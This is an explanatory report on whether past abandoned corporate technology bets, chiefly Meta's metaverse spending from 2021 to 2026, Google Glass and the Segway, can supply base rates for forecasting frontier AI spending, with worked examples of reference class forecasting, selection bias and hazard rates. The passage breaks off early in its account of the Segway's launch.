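# Abandoned corporate technology bets as evidence for forecasts of AI spending

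## What counts as an abandoned bet, and how a base rate becomes a forecast

Large companies sometimes commit billions to a technology years before anyone can tell whether it will pay. Some of these commitments grow into ordinary businesses. Companies later cut back or dropped others, including Meta's metaverse, Google Glass and the Segway. The biggest such commitment under way in December 2026 is frontier AI spending, the money that goes into training and running the most capable AI models, including the data centres built for them. Much of it is capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and networks. Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the largest operators of cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Some also comes from neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI computing and rely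 heavily on borrowed money.

One way to estimate how likely companies are to abandon their bet on AI is to divide the number of large technology bets they have abandoned by the number they have made. But people can disagree about which past bets to count, which of those were abandoned, and what it would mean for a whole industry to abandon its spending.

### Telling an abandoned bet from a smaller one

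A bet is a large, publicly announced commitment of money to a technology whose returns are still uncertain. The sponsor abandons a bet by closing it, selling it or stopping its funding. The sponsor scales it back by cutting the budget or narrowing the goal but continuing the work. A kept bet is one the sponsor continued even though it lost money and drew calls to stop.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, make a similar distinction for AI systems. They define abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop building or using a system, and non-development as the decision never to build a proposed system. A project the board turned down was therefore never a bet and should not be counted as one. They do not treat abandonment as good or bad in itself, because it can spare a company a system that does not work or end a well-designed one.

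A bet's survival is likewise weak evidence that it was a good one, since managers sometimes continue a project because of what they have already spent on it. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls this "escalation of commitment", in which people use past investment to justify further investment despite new evidence that the decision may have been wrong.

Real cases are hard to fit into these categories. The essay *Predicting Google closures* classifies 350 Google products launched before March 2013 as alive or dead. It counts Writely, a word processor, as alive because Google folded its technology into other software, even though the product itself disappeared. It also counts as alive products that Google had closed to new users or neglected for a decade. The essay classifies App Inventor, a tool for making phone apps, both ways. It first lists App Inventor among the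 products that Google handed to outsiders, which it does not count as dead, but later gives it a death date of December 2011, half a year before the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took it over.

A bet's classification also depends on when it is checked. The essay's March 2018 follow-up counts the social network Google+ as a survivor, but Google announced that October that it would shut down the consumer version. The follow-up counts Google Glass as dead, although Google was by then selling a version of the headset to businesses, so under the definitions above Glass would have been a scaled-back bet at that date.

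The definition of abandonment can change the base rate even when everyone agrees on the facts. For example, if sponsors shut down ten of forty programmes outright, and in another ten closed the product but kept funding the technology, the abandonment rate is 25% counting only the outright closures and 50% counting both groups.

### The outside view

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases, called the reference class, that ended in a given way. The argument for starting a forecast from the base rate owes most to the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977). Their paper *Intuitive Prediction* distinguishes two kinds of information. When forecasting a new novel's sales, "singular" information covers the author, style and plot, while "distributional" information covers how novels of that sort usually sell. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and give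 distributional information too little weight.

A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no union strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and a planner who thinks through the steps of the particular job tends to miss that. Kahneman and Tversky called this way of planning the internal approach. In their external approach, the planner doesn't consider how the plan might fail and instead looks at how long such projects usually take. The two approaches are now called the inside view and the outside view. According to LessWrong, a discussion forum, an early use of the terms was in a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, and "outside view" may now cover more than it first did.

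Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, turned the idea into a routine called reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Establish how outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

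Rail projects, for example, cost on average 44.7% more than forecast. A planner whose engineers estimate £1 billion for a new line would start with a forecast of about £1.45 billion, before considering how this line differs from others.

Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with a story of Kahneman's. Kahneman belonged to a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. This record implied about a 40% chance that the team would never finish, but its members had discussed only when they would finish. They carried on anyway, took eight more years, and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used.

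The story is poor evidence because the 40% came from one person's memory, and Kahneman, writing in McKinsey Quarterly, called the accuracy of the forecast "surely a fluke". He claims only that the outside view gives a rough estimate if the reference class is well chosen.

What should a forecaster do with knowledge about the case at hand? Kahneman and Tversky did not want it thrown away. They proposed pulling the intuitive estimate towards the class average, by more when such intuitions predict poorly:

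corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type average 4,000. The publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, which gives a ρ of roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. The same method applies loosely to probabilities. Suppose sponsors abandoned 40% of comparable bets, an analyst close to the company puts the chance of abandonment at 10%, and such analysts have a ρ of 0.3. The corrected figure is 40% − 0.3 × 30% = 31%. Kahneman and Tversky offered the procedure as a suggestion that nobody had yet systematically evaluated, so the result is better stated as about 30%.

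They also conceded the objection that a forecaster who always leans towards the average will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They replied that anyone who tries to pick out the exceptions will also call many ordinary cases exceptional, and that this usually does more harm. That reply only partly settles the matter for a technology whose backers believe it is the exception.

The first of the three steps is hard for new technologies. Flyvbjerg accepts that precedents for them are difficult to find, and that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any on record. Planners of fusion power plants, for example, have no fleet of past plants to use as a reference class. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), they assemble mixed classes from nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects, but it remains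 doubtful how well the patterns of risk in those projects apply to fusion.

Flyvbjerg has since become less patient with claims of novelty. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, he, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects whether theirs was unique. They then compared the 59 that scored highest for uniqueness with 6,219 other projects, and found a precedent for every one in the same organisation or industry. This is a good reason not to dismiss history. But some of the precedents were unsurprising, since five of the 59 projects were to help banks comply with regulations, which banks had done before. The finding is therefore weak evidence about spending that has no precedent in size.

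For new technologies, it is more useful to change the quantity being compared. Kahneman and Tversky point out that development costs are hard to compare across technologies, while the percentages by which they exceed their budgets are much easier to compare. The equivalent for AI would be to compare past bets by spending three years after the peak as a share of peak spending, rather than by dollar totals.

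### Why a list of famous failures gives no rate

If companies made 100 large technology bets over twenty years and abandoned 30 of them, the base rate of abandonment would be 30%. If they made 400 bets and abandoned the same 30, it would be 7.5%. A journalist's article about the 12 best-known failures would be the same in both cases. Readers can't calculate the base rate without the total number of bets, however much detail the article gives about the 12 cases.

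A list of failures is just as bad a guide to causes. Suppose celebrity chief executives championed 9 of the 12 failures on the list, but also 60 of all 100 bets and 18 of the 30 that were abandoned. The share is 60% both among all bets and among the abandoned ones, so having such a chief executive doesn't help predict whether a bet will be abandoned, even though 9 out of 12 looks like a warning sign.

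Social scientists call this error selection on the outcome, or on the dependent variable. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* describes it as one of the most durable conventions of comparative politics, in which scholars who want to understand revolutions choose revolutions as their cases. Goldfarb and Kirsch illustrate the error with racehorses in *Bubbles and Crashes*. If most Triple Crown winners ate more oats and grains than vegetables, that is no reason to change a horse's diet, because the horses that came last may have eaten the same. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, whether or not a speculative bubble had followed.

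Knowing about the problem does not seem to protect people much. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed participants five start-ups that had reached valuations above a billion dollars. Each company had both a founder who had finished college and one who had dropped out, but one group saw only the graduates and another saw only the dropouts. Participants had to acknowledge that there were plenty of counterexamples, and then bet on whether a graduate's or a dropout's company was more likely to reach a billion. Those who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout. The experiment used successes, but a reader who has just gone through the metaverse, Glass and the Segway has also seen a one-sided set of examples.

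Selection can also hide failures. Ewusi-Mensah and Przasnyski (1995), in *Learning from Abandoned Information Systems Development Projects*, surveyed companies about IT projects they had abandoned, and the responses suggested that most organisations keep no records of them. Quiet failures are harder to find than famous ones, so a count from public sources can be too low as well as too high. A publicly announced bet of several billion dollars is harder to hide than an internal IT project, which is one reason to restrict the definition to such bets.

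A base rate also has to include the projects that are still running. *Predicting Google closures* took its starting list of dead products from a newspaper analysis of 39 that Google had shut down, which had lasted 1,459 days on average. That average is a poor guide to how long a surviving product will last, because most survivors might never be shut down. When the essay included surviving products, the estimated median life was 2,824 days, though its author had also searched harder for older products.

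### From a rate to a chance over several years

"Sponsors abandoned 30%" means one thing if it took them two years and another if it took twenty. The hazard rate deals with this. It is the chance that a bet still alive at the start of a year is abandoned during it. If the hazard rate is h and stays the same from year to year, the chance that a bet survives t years is:

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

With a hazard of 10% a year, the chance that a bet survives five years is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that it is abandoned is about 41%. Adding 10% five times would give 50%, which is too high because each year's 10% applies only to the bets not yet abandoned.

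Estimating h requires accounting for censored cases, which are bets still running when the data end, so their final outcome is unknown. In a hypothetical sample of ten bets, sponsors abandoned four, in their first, second, fourth and fifth years. Six are still running, four of them after four years and two after six. The abandoned bets began 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 = 12 bet-years, and the survivors add 16 + 12 = 28. Four abandonments in 40 bet-years give a hazard of 10% a year and a ten-year survival of 0.9^10, or 35%.

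Two shortcuts for handling bets that are still running give badly wrong estimates of ten-year survival. Leaving those bets out gives four abandonments in 12 bet-years, which is a hazard of 33% a year and a ten-year survival of about 2%. Counting them as permanent successes gives a survival of 60%.

A constant hazard is a simplifying assumption. In the Google data, the risk was highest early in a product's life and seemed to level off after about 2,000 days. Products that old mostly dated from around 2005 or before, so the lower risk may reflect a different era at Google rather than age. If large bets behave similarly, a bet several years old is safer than a new one, and the forecast should start from the age it has already reached. For example, if half of all bets survive five years and a fifth survive ten, a bet now five years old has a 0.20 / 0.50 = 40% chance of reaching ten.

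### Four events that a forecast might mean

The forecasts "AI spending will collapse" and "the AI boom will last" can both come true in the same year, depending on what the speakers mean. Suppose five companies each spend $100 billion a year on frontier AI, $500 billion in all, after spending grew 50% the year before.

| Event | What it could look like | Past cases that could supply a base rate |
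|---|---|---|
| One company quits | Four companies remain; the total may fall to $400 billion, or rise if they spend more | Bets by single companies |
| Total spending falls for a year | $500 billion becomes $450 billion | Investment booms across an industry |
| Total spending falls by half | $500 billion becomes $250 billion | The severe busts among those booms |
| Growth merely slows | $500 billion becomes $600 billion, a rise of 20% | Almost any boom as it matures |

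Three of these events are nested. If spending halves within a year, it has also fallen that year, and a fall after a year of growth is also a slowdown. A fall must therefore be at least as likely as a halving, and a slowdown at least as likely as a fall. A forecaster who gives a one-year halving 20% and a fall 15% has made a mistake, whatever the evidence. One company's exit has no fixed place in this order, because the other four can spend enough to make up for it.

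Most stories about abandoned bets concern single companies, so they bear most directly on the first event. Using them to forecast the total requires an assumption about how closely the companies' decisions are linked. If each of the five has a 10% chance of quitting within a year and they decide independently, the chance that at least one quits is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, and the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. If they would only ever quit together, both chances are 10%. The true chances presumably lie in between, since the companies draw on the same investors and compete for many of the same customers, but the single-company rate isn't enough to determine where.

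Total spending can also fall without any company abandoning its bet. If all five companies cut their budgets by 15%, for example, the total drops by $75 billion.

The opposite forecast, persistence, is that frontier AI spending will stay at or above a stated level until a stated date. A forecaster has to give both. If spending dropped from $500 billion to $400 billion next year and stayed there, a forecast of "at least $350 billion a year for three years" would be right, but a forecast of "no decline" would be wrong.

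## Meta's metaverse, 2021 to 2026

Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, wanted to build a metaverse, a set of shared virtual spaces that people would enter through headsets, glasses and ordinary screens. The division responsible will have lost about $100 billion from 2020 through 2026. Meta has closed some metaverse products and shrunk others, but it still spends billions of dollars a year on the rest.

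### The goal and the losses

When he announced the new name, Zuckerberg said he hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade. Meta's main attempt to build it was Horizon Worlds, an app in which people appear as animated figures, build small virtual places and visit each other's. It launched in 2021 on Quest, Meta's line of virtual reality (VR) headsets, which replace the wearer's view of the room with a virtual scene.

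Meta's metaverse work belongs to its Reality Labs division, which also makes smart glasses. Reality Labs lost $19.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $2.2 billion (Meta, 2026). The table adds the earlier years from the company's annual reports. Its last column compares each loss with the operating profit from Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Meta's other apps, which funds the division.

| Year | Reality Labs revenue | Reality Labs operating loss | Loss as a share of the apps' profit |
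|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.3 billion | $10.2 billion | 18% |
| 2022 | $2.2 billion | $13.7 billion | 32% |
| 2023 | $1.9 billion | $16.1 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $17.7 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $2.2 billion | $19.2 billion | 19% |

Reality Labs' revenue hardly changed in five years, while its annual loss almost doubled. By 2025 it was spending nearly ten dollars for every dollar it took in. But Meta's advertising profit grew faster than these losses after 2022, so the losses used up a smaller share of that profit.

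The five losses add up to $77 billion. Cripps, in *Meta Reverses Horizon Worlds VR Shutdown Days After Announcing It*, gives $83.6 billion since 2020, and another common figure is nearly $80 billion since late 2020. The totals differ mainly because they start at different dates. All of them overstate what Meta spent on virtual worlds, since Reality Labs also pays for smart glasses and research into augmented reality, which adds images to the wearer's view of the real world. Meta's results don't show how much of the loss comes from each.

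### How many people used Horizon Worlds

The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022 that Meta had aimed for 500,000 monthly users of Horizon Worlds by the end of that year, then lowered the target to 280,000. TweakTown wrote at about that time that Meta was struggling to reach 200,000. According to Cripps, the platform never passed a few hundred thousand.

Zuckerberg's hope of reaching a billion people covered the whole metaverse, including other companies' products, and his decade runs until 2031, so these numbers don't prove him wrong. But Horizon Worlds was Meta's main way into the metaverse, and its audience would have had to grow about 5,000-fold to reach a billion.

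The phone version, which Meta added later, has done better, though it is hard to tell by how much. Samantha Ryan, a vice-president at Reality Labs, wrote in *Our Renewed Focus in 2026* that its monthly users grew more than fourfold in 2025, but she gave no starting figure. Ahmad (2026) reported in *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash* that people had downloaded the app 45 million times by March 2026, with downloads up 53% on the year before. Some of them probably installed it for reasons other than interest in virtual worlds, because Quest owners use the same app to manage their headsets.

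### The investor revolt of autumn 2022

In July 2022 Meta reported its first fall in quarterly revenue since it went public, of 1%. On 24 October Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published an open letter telling the company to get its "mojo back". Botros (2022), in *Less metaverse and more layoffs*, set out its three demands:

1. Cut the cost of staff by at least 20%.
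2. Cut capex by at least $5 billion a year, from about $30 billion.
3. Keep investment in the metaverse below $5 billion a year.

Meta was then putting about $10 billion a year into the metaverse, according to Tech Newsday's *Altimeter wants Meta to cut spending and jobs* (2022). Gerstner expected the three steps together to double Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, to $40 billion a year.

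Gerstner objected to the scale of Meta's investment in the metaverse, which Meta itself said could take 10 to 15 years to show results, but he did not ask the company to give up on it. He wrote that people were confused about what the word even meant, but that this might not have mattered at $1–2 billion a year. He called an estimated total of more than $100 billion "super-sized and terrifying". That estimate has held up well. Cripps's total plus the $18–19 billion that Meta expects Reality Labs to lose in 2026 comes to about $102 billion over seven years.

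The letter's second demand was that Meta limit its capex to $25 billion. Gerstner complained that Meta's capex exceeded that of Apple, Tesla, Twitter, Snap and Uber combined, but he also wanted Meta to keep investing in AI to improve its existing products. AI needs data centres and chips, which are capex, and in 2025 Meta's capex was $72.2 billion, almost three times the recommended limit. Gerstner was right to doubt the metaverse, but he was also asking Meta to hold back the spending on which its later AI work relied. Whether that later spending will pay off is still unknown, so it's too early to say that Gerstner was wrong about capex.

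Altimeter owned only about 0.1% of Meta, but many other shareholders were selling. Altimeter noted in its letter that Meta's shares had fallen 55% in 18 months, while those of other big technology companies had fallen 19% on average. Perhaps a third of Meta's drop therefore reflected a sector-wide decline. Some of the rest must have come from its weak advertising business, so the share price is a poor measure of what investors thought of the metaverse alone.

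Zuckerberg replied two days later, when Meta presented its quarterly results. He asked investors for patience, and the company forecast that Reality Labs would lose significantly more in 2023. Equity Mates' *Time to get fit* reported that the share price had fallen 22% in a week and 70% since the start of the year.

Meta then did much of what Altimeter had asked, except on the metaverse. In November 2022 it announced layoffs of more than 11,000 people, about 13% of its staff. Capex fell from about $32 billion in 2022 to about $28 billion in 2023. Reality Labs' loss rose from $13.7 billion to $16.1 billion over the same period.

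### Why Zuckerberg could carry on

At most listed companies, a chief executive who answered such a fall by forecasting larger losses would risk being replaced, because shareholders can vote out directors who refuse to act. Meta, however, has two classes of shares. The public buys shares that carry one vote each, while Zuckerberg holds most of the shares that carry ten.

A shareholder with a small stake can therefore outvote everyone else. If a founder owns 14 of every 100 shares, and those shares carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, the founder has 140 votes to the other shareholders' 86, or 62% of the total. Fortune's *You can’t blame investors for being skeptical of Meta’s enormous AI outlay* (2024) concluded that the board can't fire Zuckerberg, whom it called "a law unto himself."

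Zuckerberg's voting control would have done little to sustain Reality Labs if Meta had lacked the money to fund it. In 2022, a bad year for Meta, its apps still earned about three times what Reality Labs lost. If Meta had needed to borrow to cover those losses, Zuckerberg would have had to persuade lenders, over whom his votes gave him no power.

It is unclear how much difference the control made, because nobody knows whether an ordinary board would have cut Reality Labs in 2022. Even Altimeter wanted it smaller rather than closed. But investors had no way to force a change, and the annual loss kept rising for three more years. A forecaster in late 2022 who took the revolt as a sign that Meta would soon pull back from the metaverse would have been badly wrong.

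However, voting control protects a bet only while the founder still wants it. Meta's chief executive had the same voting power when the company made its 2026 cuts, but his priorities had changed. Founder control is a reason to forecast a lower chance that investors force an early end to a bet, but it is of little help in estimating the chance that the founder loses interest.

### The retreat, 2024 to 2026

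Press reports of cuts began well before the losses fell. In July 2024, Meta reportedly wanted to save about 20% on Reality Labs' hardware by 2026, but the division's loss still grew by 8% in 2025.

In December 2025 the press reported that Meta planned to cut its metaverse budget by up to 30%. The company confirmed that month that it was moving some of the money to AI glasses and other wearables. On 12 January 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Jobs at Company’s Reality Labs Division* reported that in late 2025 Zuckerberg had asked executives to look for savings. About 1,500 people lost their jobs in January, according to heise online's *After Meta's course change*.

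Meta also closed three VR game studios it had bought, cancelled the sequel to a Batman game, and announced the end of Horizon Workrooms, an app for holding meetings in VR. UploadVR's *Meta CTO Explains Layoffs & Strategy Shift* reported that Meta stopped selling its headset service to businesses too. A fourth studio, Camouflaj, stayed open with far fewer staff and later stopped making VR games.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer and the head of Reality Labs, explained the job cuts in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath: "VR is growing less quickly than we hoped". *Why Meta did its big metaverse layoffs* (Heath, 2026) attributes the cuts to headset sales that had failed to take off. Bosworth said Meta moved Horizon Worlds to phones because its developers had to build everything twice, once for phones and once for headsets, and most of the users were on phones.

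Ryan's post helps explain the studio closures. People spent 86% of their time in Meta's headsets using other companies' apps, so Meta could close its own studios and keep most of that use. Her account of the market was otherwise more optimistic than Bosworth's, but its figures are modest. Customers spent about as much on the Quest platform in 2025 as in 2024.

Reality Labs' losses fell more slowly than headlines about Meta's retreat suggested. It lost $8.65 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $8.74 billion a year earlier (Meta, 2026). Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports a third-quarter loss of $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million. Revenue fell 6% because Meta sold fewer Quest headsets, although sales of AI glasses grew. Over the first nine months of 2026, Reality Labs lost about $12.8 billion, only 3% less than in the same months of 2025, despite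 the layoffs and closures.

Meta plans a larger drop in 2027, when it expects a loss of about $15 billion. Zuckerberg told investors that the division should move towards profitability after that. Its revenue is around $2 billion a year, so to make a profit it would have to cut most of its costs or sell far more glasses.

### What happened to Horizon Worlds in VR

On 17 March 2026 Meta told users that Horizon Worlds would stop working on Quest headsets on 15 June but continue on phones and the web. About a day later, Bosworth announced on Instagram that the app would stay in VR after all, because fans had written to say how much they cared about it.

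He was keeping less of Horizon Worlds in headsets than the headlines suggested. Road to VR's *Meta to Keep Existing 'Horizon Worlds' VR Experiences on Life Support* quotes him as saying that worlds built with the app's older software would keep running in headsets, but "We're not bringing new games". Meta would put most of its effort into phones and the newer software it had written for them. *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* (Luna, 2026) explains that worlds made with that newer software were the ones Meta still intended to withdraw from headsets.

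A few days before 15 June, Whitfield (2026) wrote in *Horizon Worlds Leaves VR for Good on Sunday* that creators would lose the tools to build, update or publish worlds from inside a headset on that date. The article's dates are unreliable, since it puts the March reversal in April and its title says Sunday, although 15 June fell on a Monday. But its main claim fits what Bosworth had said about new games. Whitfield compares what is left to a museum, which seems fair for an app that was designed for its users to keep building.

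Meta revised the March decision and carried out part of it. People can still visit the old worlds with a headset, but Meta has stopped developing the headset version.

Meta has also changed its plans for the phone version. At its conference in September 2026, the company said that most of Horizon Worlds would move to a new app called Horizon Create, where people make and play two- and three-dimensional phone games with the help of AI tools. The existing Horizon app would become an app for headset owners. By 19 November, Luna reports, some users had received a redesign that opened on the VR store and no longer had a feed of worlds. Horizon Worlds began as a place for people to meet in VR, but the part still under development is mainly a service for phone games.

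### How AI competed for the same money

In October 2026, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would invest in VR more slowly so that it could prioritize "personal superintelligence," its name for highly capable AI that serves individual users.

Meta probably did not need to cut metaverse spending to pay for AI. Reality Labs' loss should fall by $3–4 billion between 2026 and 2027, while Meta's capex forecast for 2026, as of July, was $130–145 billion. The saving equals about 2–3% of that capex, so Meta could build nearly as many data centres without it.

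Reality Labs looks much more expensive when compared with the cash Meta had left over. Meta's free cash flow was $784 million in the second quarter of 2026, down from $8.5 billion a year earlier, while Reality Labs had an operating loss of $4.6 billion in the same quarter. The comparison is rough because an operating loss includes some costs that use no cash, such as shares given to employees. Still, the loss became harder for Meta to ignore as its free cash flow shrank.

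The metaverse may also have made some investors trust Meta less. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*, discussing Meta's 2026 spending plans, called Reality Labs a "scarring" misallocation of capital and said it was making investors doubt the AI spending too. Morningstar's analysts were less worried and thought the shares were cheap. If they were right about other investors, cutting Reality Labs helped Meta beyond saving money, because it showed that Zuckerberg was willing to stop a project.

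It is unclear whether Meta would have cut the metaverse without AI. Weak headset sales were reason enough, and Bosworth cited them, but sales had been weak for years and Meta had responded by spending more. Meta made serious cuts only after Zuckerberg had found a different technology to believe in, AI, which also needed much more of the company's cash. The two causes can't be separated any further on the available evidence, partly because smart glasses, which received some of the metaverse's budget, sell well and are also an AI product.

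### Abandonment or scaling back

Different parts of the metaverse have ended in different ways:

| Part of the bet | Position in late 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Labs as a whole | Expected loss of $18–19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027 | Scaled back |
| Horizon Worlds in VR | Old worlds still open, no new games | Scaled back, and close to abandoned |
| Horizon Worlds on phones | Moving to Horizon Create | Continued with a narrower goal |
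| VR meetings and headsets for businesses | Meta announced the end of both in January 2026 | Abandoned |
| Meta's own VR game studios | Three closed in 2026, one moved away from VR | Mostly abandoned |
| VR headsets | Quest 3 and 3S still on sale, new VR glasses due in spring 2027 | Scaled back |
| Smart glasses | Growing sales and a larger share of the budget | Continued and expanded |

Meta's headset business has shrunk but continues. Luna (2026) reports in *Meta Is Winding Down Quest 2 & Quest Pro Support Next Year* that Meta will stop adding features to two older models, the Quest 2 and Quest Pro, after an update due to reach all devices by March 2027. Meta has announced no new Quest, and Zuckerberg says it will release VR devices only when it has a major breakthrough. He cites the VR glasses, priced at $1,299.99, as an example of one. They weigh about 100 grams and connect by cable to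 a separate computing unit. Meta is pitching them for films, live sport and work, whereas it sold the Quest as an affordable games machine.

Meta also still funds outside developers. Tocchio (2026), in *Meta Has Over $120M In Funding For Third-Party VR Games*, takes the $120 million as a sign that Meta wants to remain a significant publisher of VR games. The sum is less than 1% of what Reality Labs will lose this year, so it shows that Meta hasn't left VR games but little about how committed it is to them.

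Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company that became Meta's VR business, called the idea that Meta was abandoning VR "obviously false". By this report's definitions he is right, and the bet as a whole counts as scaled back rather than abandoned, because Meta is still funding it and plans to lose $15 billion on it next year.

The best argument for calling the bet abandoned is that Meta is still spending the money but no longer pursuing the original goal. Zuckerberg renamed the company after a shared virtual world, and Meta no longer develops the headset version of the one it built. Much of the money now goes to products that don't depend on a metaverse. Someone who defines the bet as "a billion people in virtual worlds" can reasonably say that Meta has given it up in practice, even if the company has never said so.

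How the bet is defined affects how the case counts in a base rate. If the bet is Reality Labs, it is a censored case, because Meta has not abandoned it in the five years since the renaming. Its planned loss for 2027 is 78% of the 2025 peak, a mild decline so far. If the bet is Horizon Worlds in VR, Meta all but ended it within five years of launch. A forecaster should pick one definition before counting and apply it to every company, since most large bets include some product that the sponsor has closed.

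## Google Glass and the Segway

Google Glass was a spectacle frame with a small screen and a camera. The Segway was a two-wheeled, self-balancing electric vehicle that people rode standing up. Both worked, and many people enjoyed trying them, but few wanted one at the price. Businesses and police forces kept buying them for some years. Segway production ended in 2020, and Google stopped selling Glass in 2023.

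### Glass as a consumer product

Google announced Glass in April 2012. Google X, the company's laboratory for long-range projects, developed it. A prism above one eye showed the wearer an image about as large as a 25-inch screen seen from eight feet away. The wearer could take photographs, record video, search the web or get directions by speaking or stroking a touchpad on the frame.

That June, Google demonstrated Glass at its developer conference in San Francisco. Four skydivers wearing the device jumped from an airship and landed on the roof of the conference centre while the audience inside watched through the devices' cameras. Developers at the event could order a prototype, the Explorer Edition, for $1,500. In early 2013 Google used a social media contest to choose another 8,000 people who could buy one at the same price, if they collected it in one of three American cities. Google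 took in at most $12 million from this group.

Google opened sales of Glass to the American public for a day in April 2014 and said its limited stock had sold out. It sold more in May, and in June it launched Glass in Britain at £1,000.

By then the camera had caused a lot of trouble, because people near a wearer couldn't easily tell whether it was filming them. A Seattle bar banned Glass in March 2013, before the first Explorers received theirs. Eight members of the US Congress wrote to Google in May to ask about privacy, and Google soon banned facial recognition apps. In October 2014 the trade bodies for American cinemas and film studios told audiences to switch off such devices and put them away.

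Google stopped selling the Explorer Edition in January 2015, seven months after the British launch. It put Tony Fadell, a former Apple executive, in charge of redesigning Glass, but never released another consumer version.

### Glass at work

Some professionals had already found a use for Google Glass. By mid-2015 hundreds of people were trying an Augmedix app that let doctors stream a consultation to a remote assistant, who wrote up the notes. Augmedix claimed this could save a doctor up to 15 hours a week.

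In July 2017 Google announced an Enterprise Edition of Glass, after companies including Boeing and General Electric had tested the headset in their factories. It can show technicians the next instruction while they work with both hands. The price is also easier to justify at work. If a technician's time costs $50 an hour, a $1,500 headset pays for itself once it has saved 30 hours, while consumers have no comparable saving. Employers can set rules about when the camera is on.

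Google released a second Enterprise Edition in 2019, with a better camera and optional safety frames, and ended sales in March 2023. The business versions were on sale for more than five years, compared with less than two for the Explorer Edition, but businesses never bought enough of them for Google to keep selling them.

### Google's return to smart glasses

Google had started work on a successor before it stopped selling Glass. By 2021 it was developing an augmented reality headset called Project Iris, and it bought two companies, North and Raxium, to help. It showed a version in public in 2022, then dropped the project in 2023 during company-wide layoffs. In December 2024 it announced Android XR, an operating system for headsets and glasses.

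The first Android XR glasses went on pre-order on 12 November 2026. Google's announcement, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair* (Izadi, 2026), lists a 12-megapixel camera and hands-free help from Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Samsung engineered the glasses, and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster designed the frames. Warby Parker's glasses start at $395 and Gentle Monster's at $449, according to *You can finally pre-order Samsung’s smart glasses with Android XR* (Mehta, 2026). Buyers in the United States and South Korea can get them from 10 December.

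The Explorer Edition cost almost four times as much as the cheapest new pair, even before adjusting for inflation. But the new glasses have no screen, as Rutherford (2026) points out in *The first batch of Android XR smartglasses made me rethink my stance*. Google has returned to a camera and a voice assistant worn on the face, without the display that set Glass apart. The new pair is also slightly heavier, at about 41 grams compared with 36 for the Explorer Edition.

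Google is also entering a market in which Meta's glasses already sell well. Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google and Samsung's smart glasses are here, and they're cheaper than Meta's* that Google has priced its glasses below Meta's.

The old objection to smart glasses remains. Lee (2026), in *I went hands-on with Samsung's new game-changing AI smartglasses*, liked the glasses in July but thought the public mood was against them. Tom's Guide's *Google's XR product chief warns 'people won't wear' new AI glasses* reports a similar worry inside Google, that people won't wear the glasses unless the company protects privacy.

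In early December 2026, nobody yet knows how well they will sell. Google has cut the price and kept the camera, so sales in 2027 should give some idea of whether price or privacy did more harm to Glass. The evidence will be imperfect because the assistant is also far better than it was in 2013 and the frames look like ordinary glasses.

### Secrecy and predictions before the Segway

The Segway's inventor, Dean Kamen, had grown rich from medical devices such as the first portable insulin pump. In the 1990s, engineers at his company, DEKA, were developing a wheelchair that could climb stairs and balance on two wheels. One of their test machines resembled a coffee table on two wheels. According to Slate's *This Is Going to Change the World* (2021), an engineer jumped onto it and found that leaning forward made it move. Kamen code-named the resulting vehicle Ginger and gave it its own secret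 department.

In 1999 Dean Kamen, the Segway's inventor, let a journalist, Steve Kemper, watch its development from inside. Kemper's book *Code Name Ginger* (2003) is the fullest account of the project, but his access ended in January 2001, when the website Inside.com obtained his book proposal. The proposal quoted Steve Jobs of Apple comparing the invention's importance to that of the personal computer, but didn't say what the invention was. For most of a year, people guessed that it was a hovercraft or an antigravity machine.

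The predictions stayed just as large after the Segway was revealed. Time magazine, which had three months of access before the launch in December 2001, reported that Kamen believed the Segway would displace cars much as cars had displaced horse-drawn carriages. John Doerr of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, one of the Segway's main backers, predicted that the company would reach $1 billion in sales faster than any before it. By contrast, the Associated Press headlined its story *Much-hyped invention's a scooter*.

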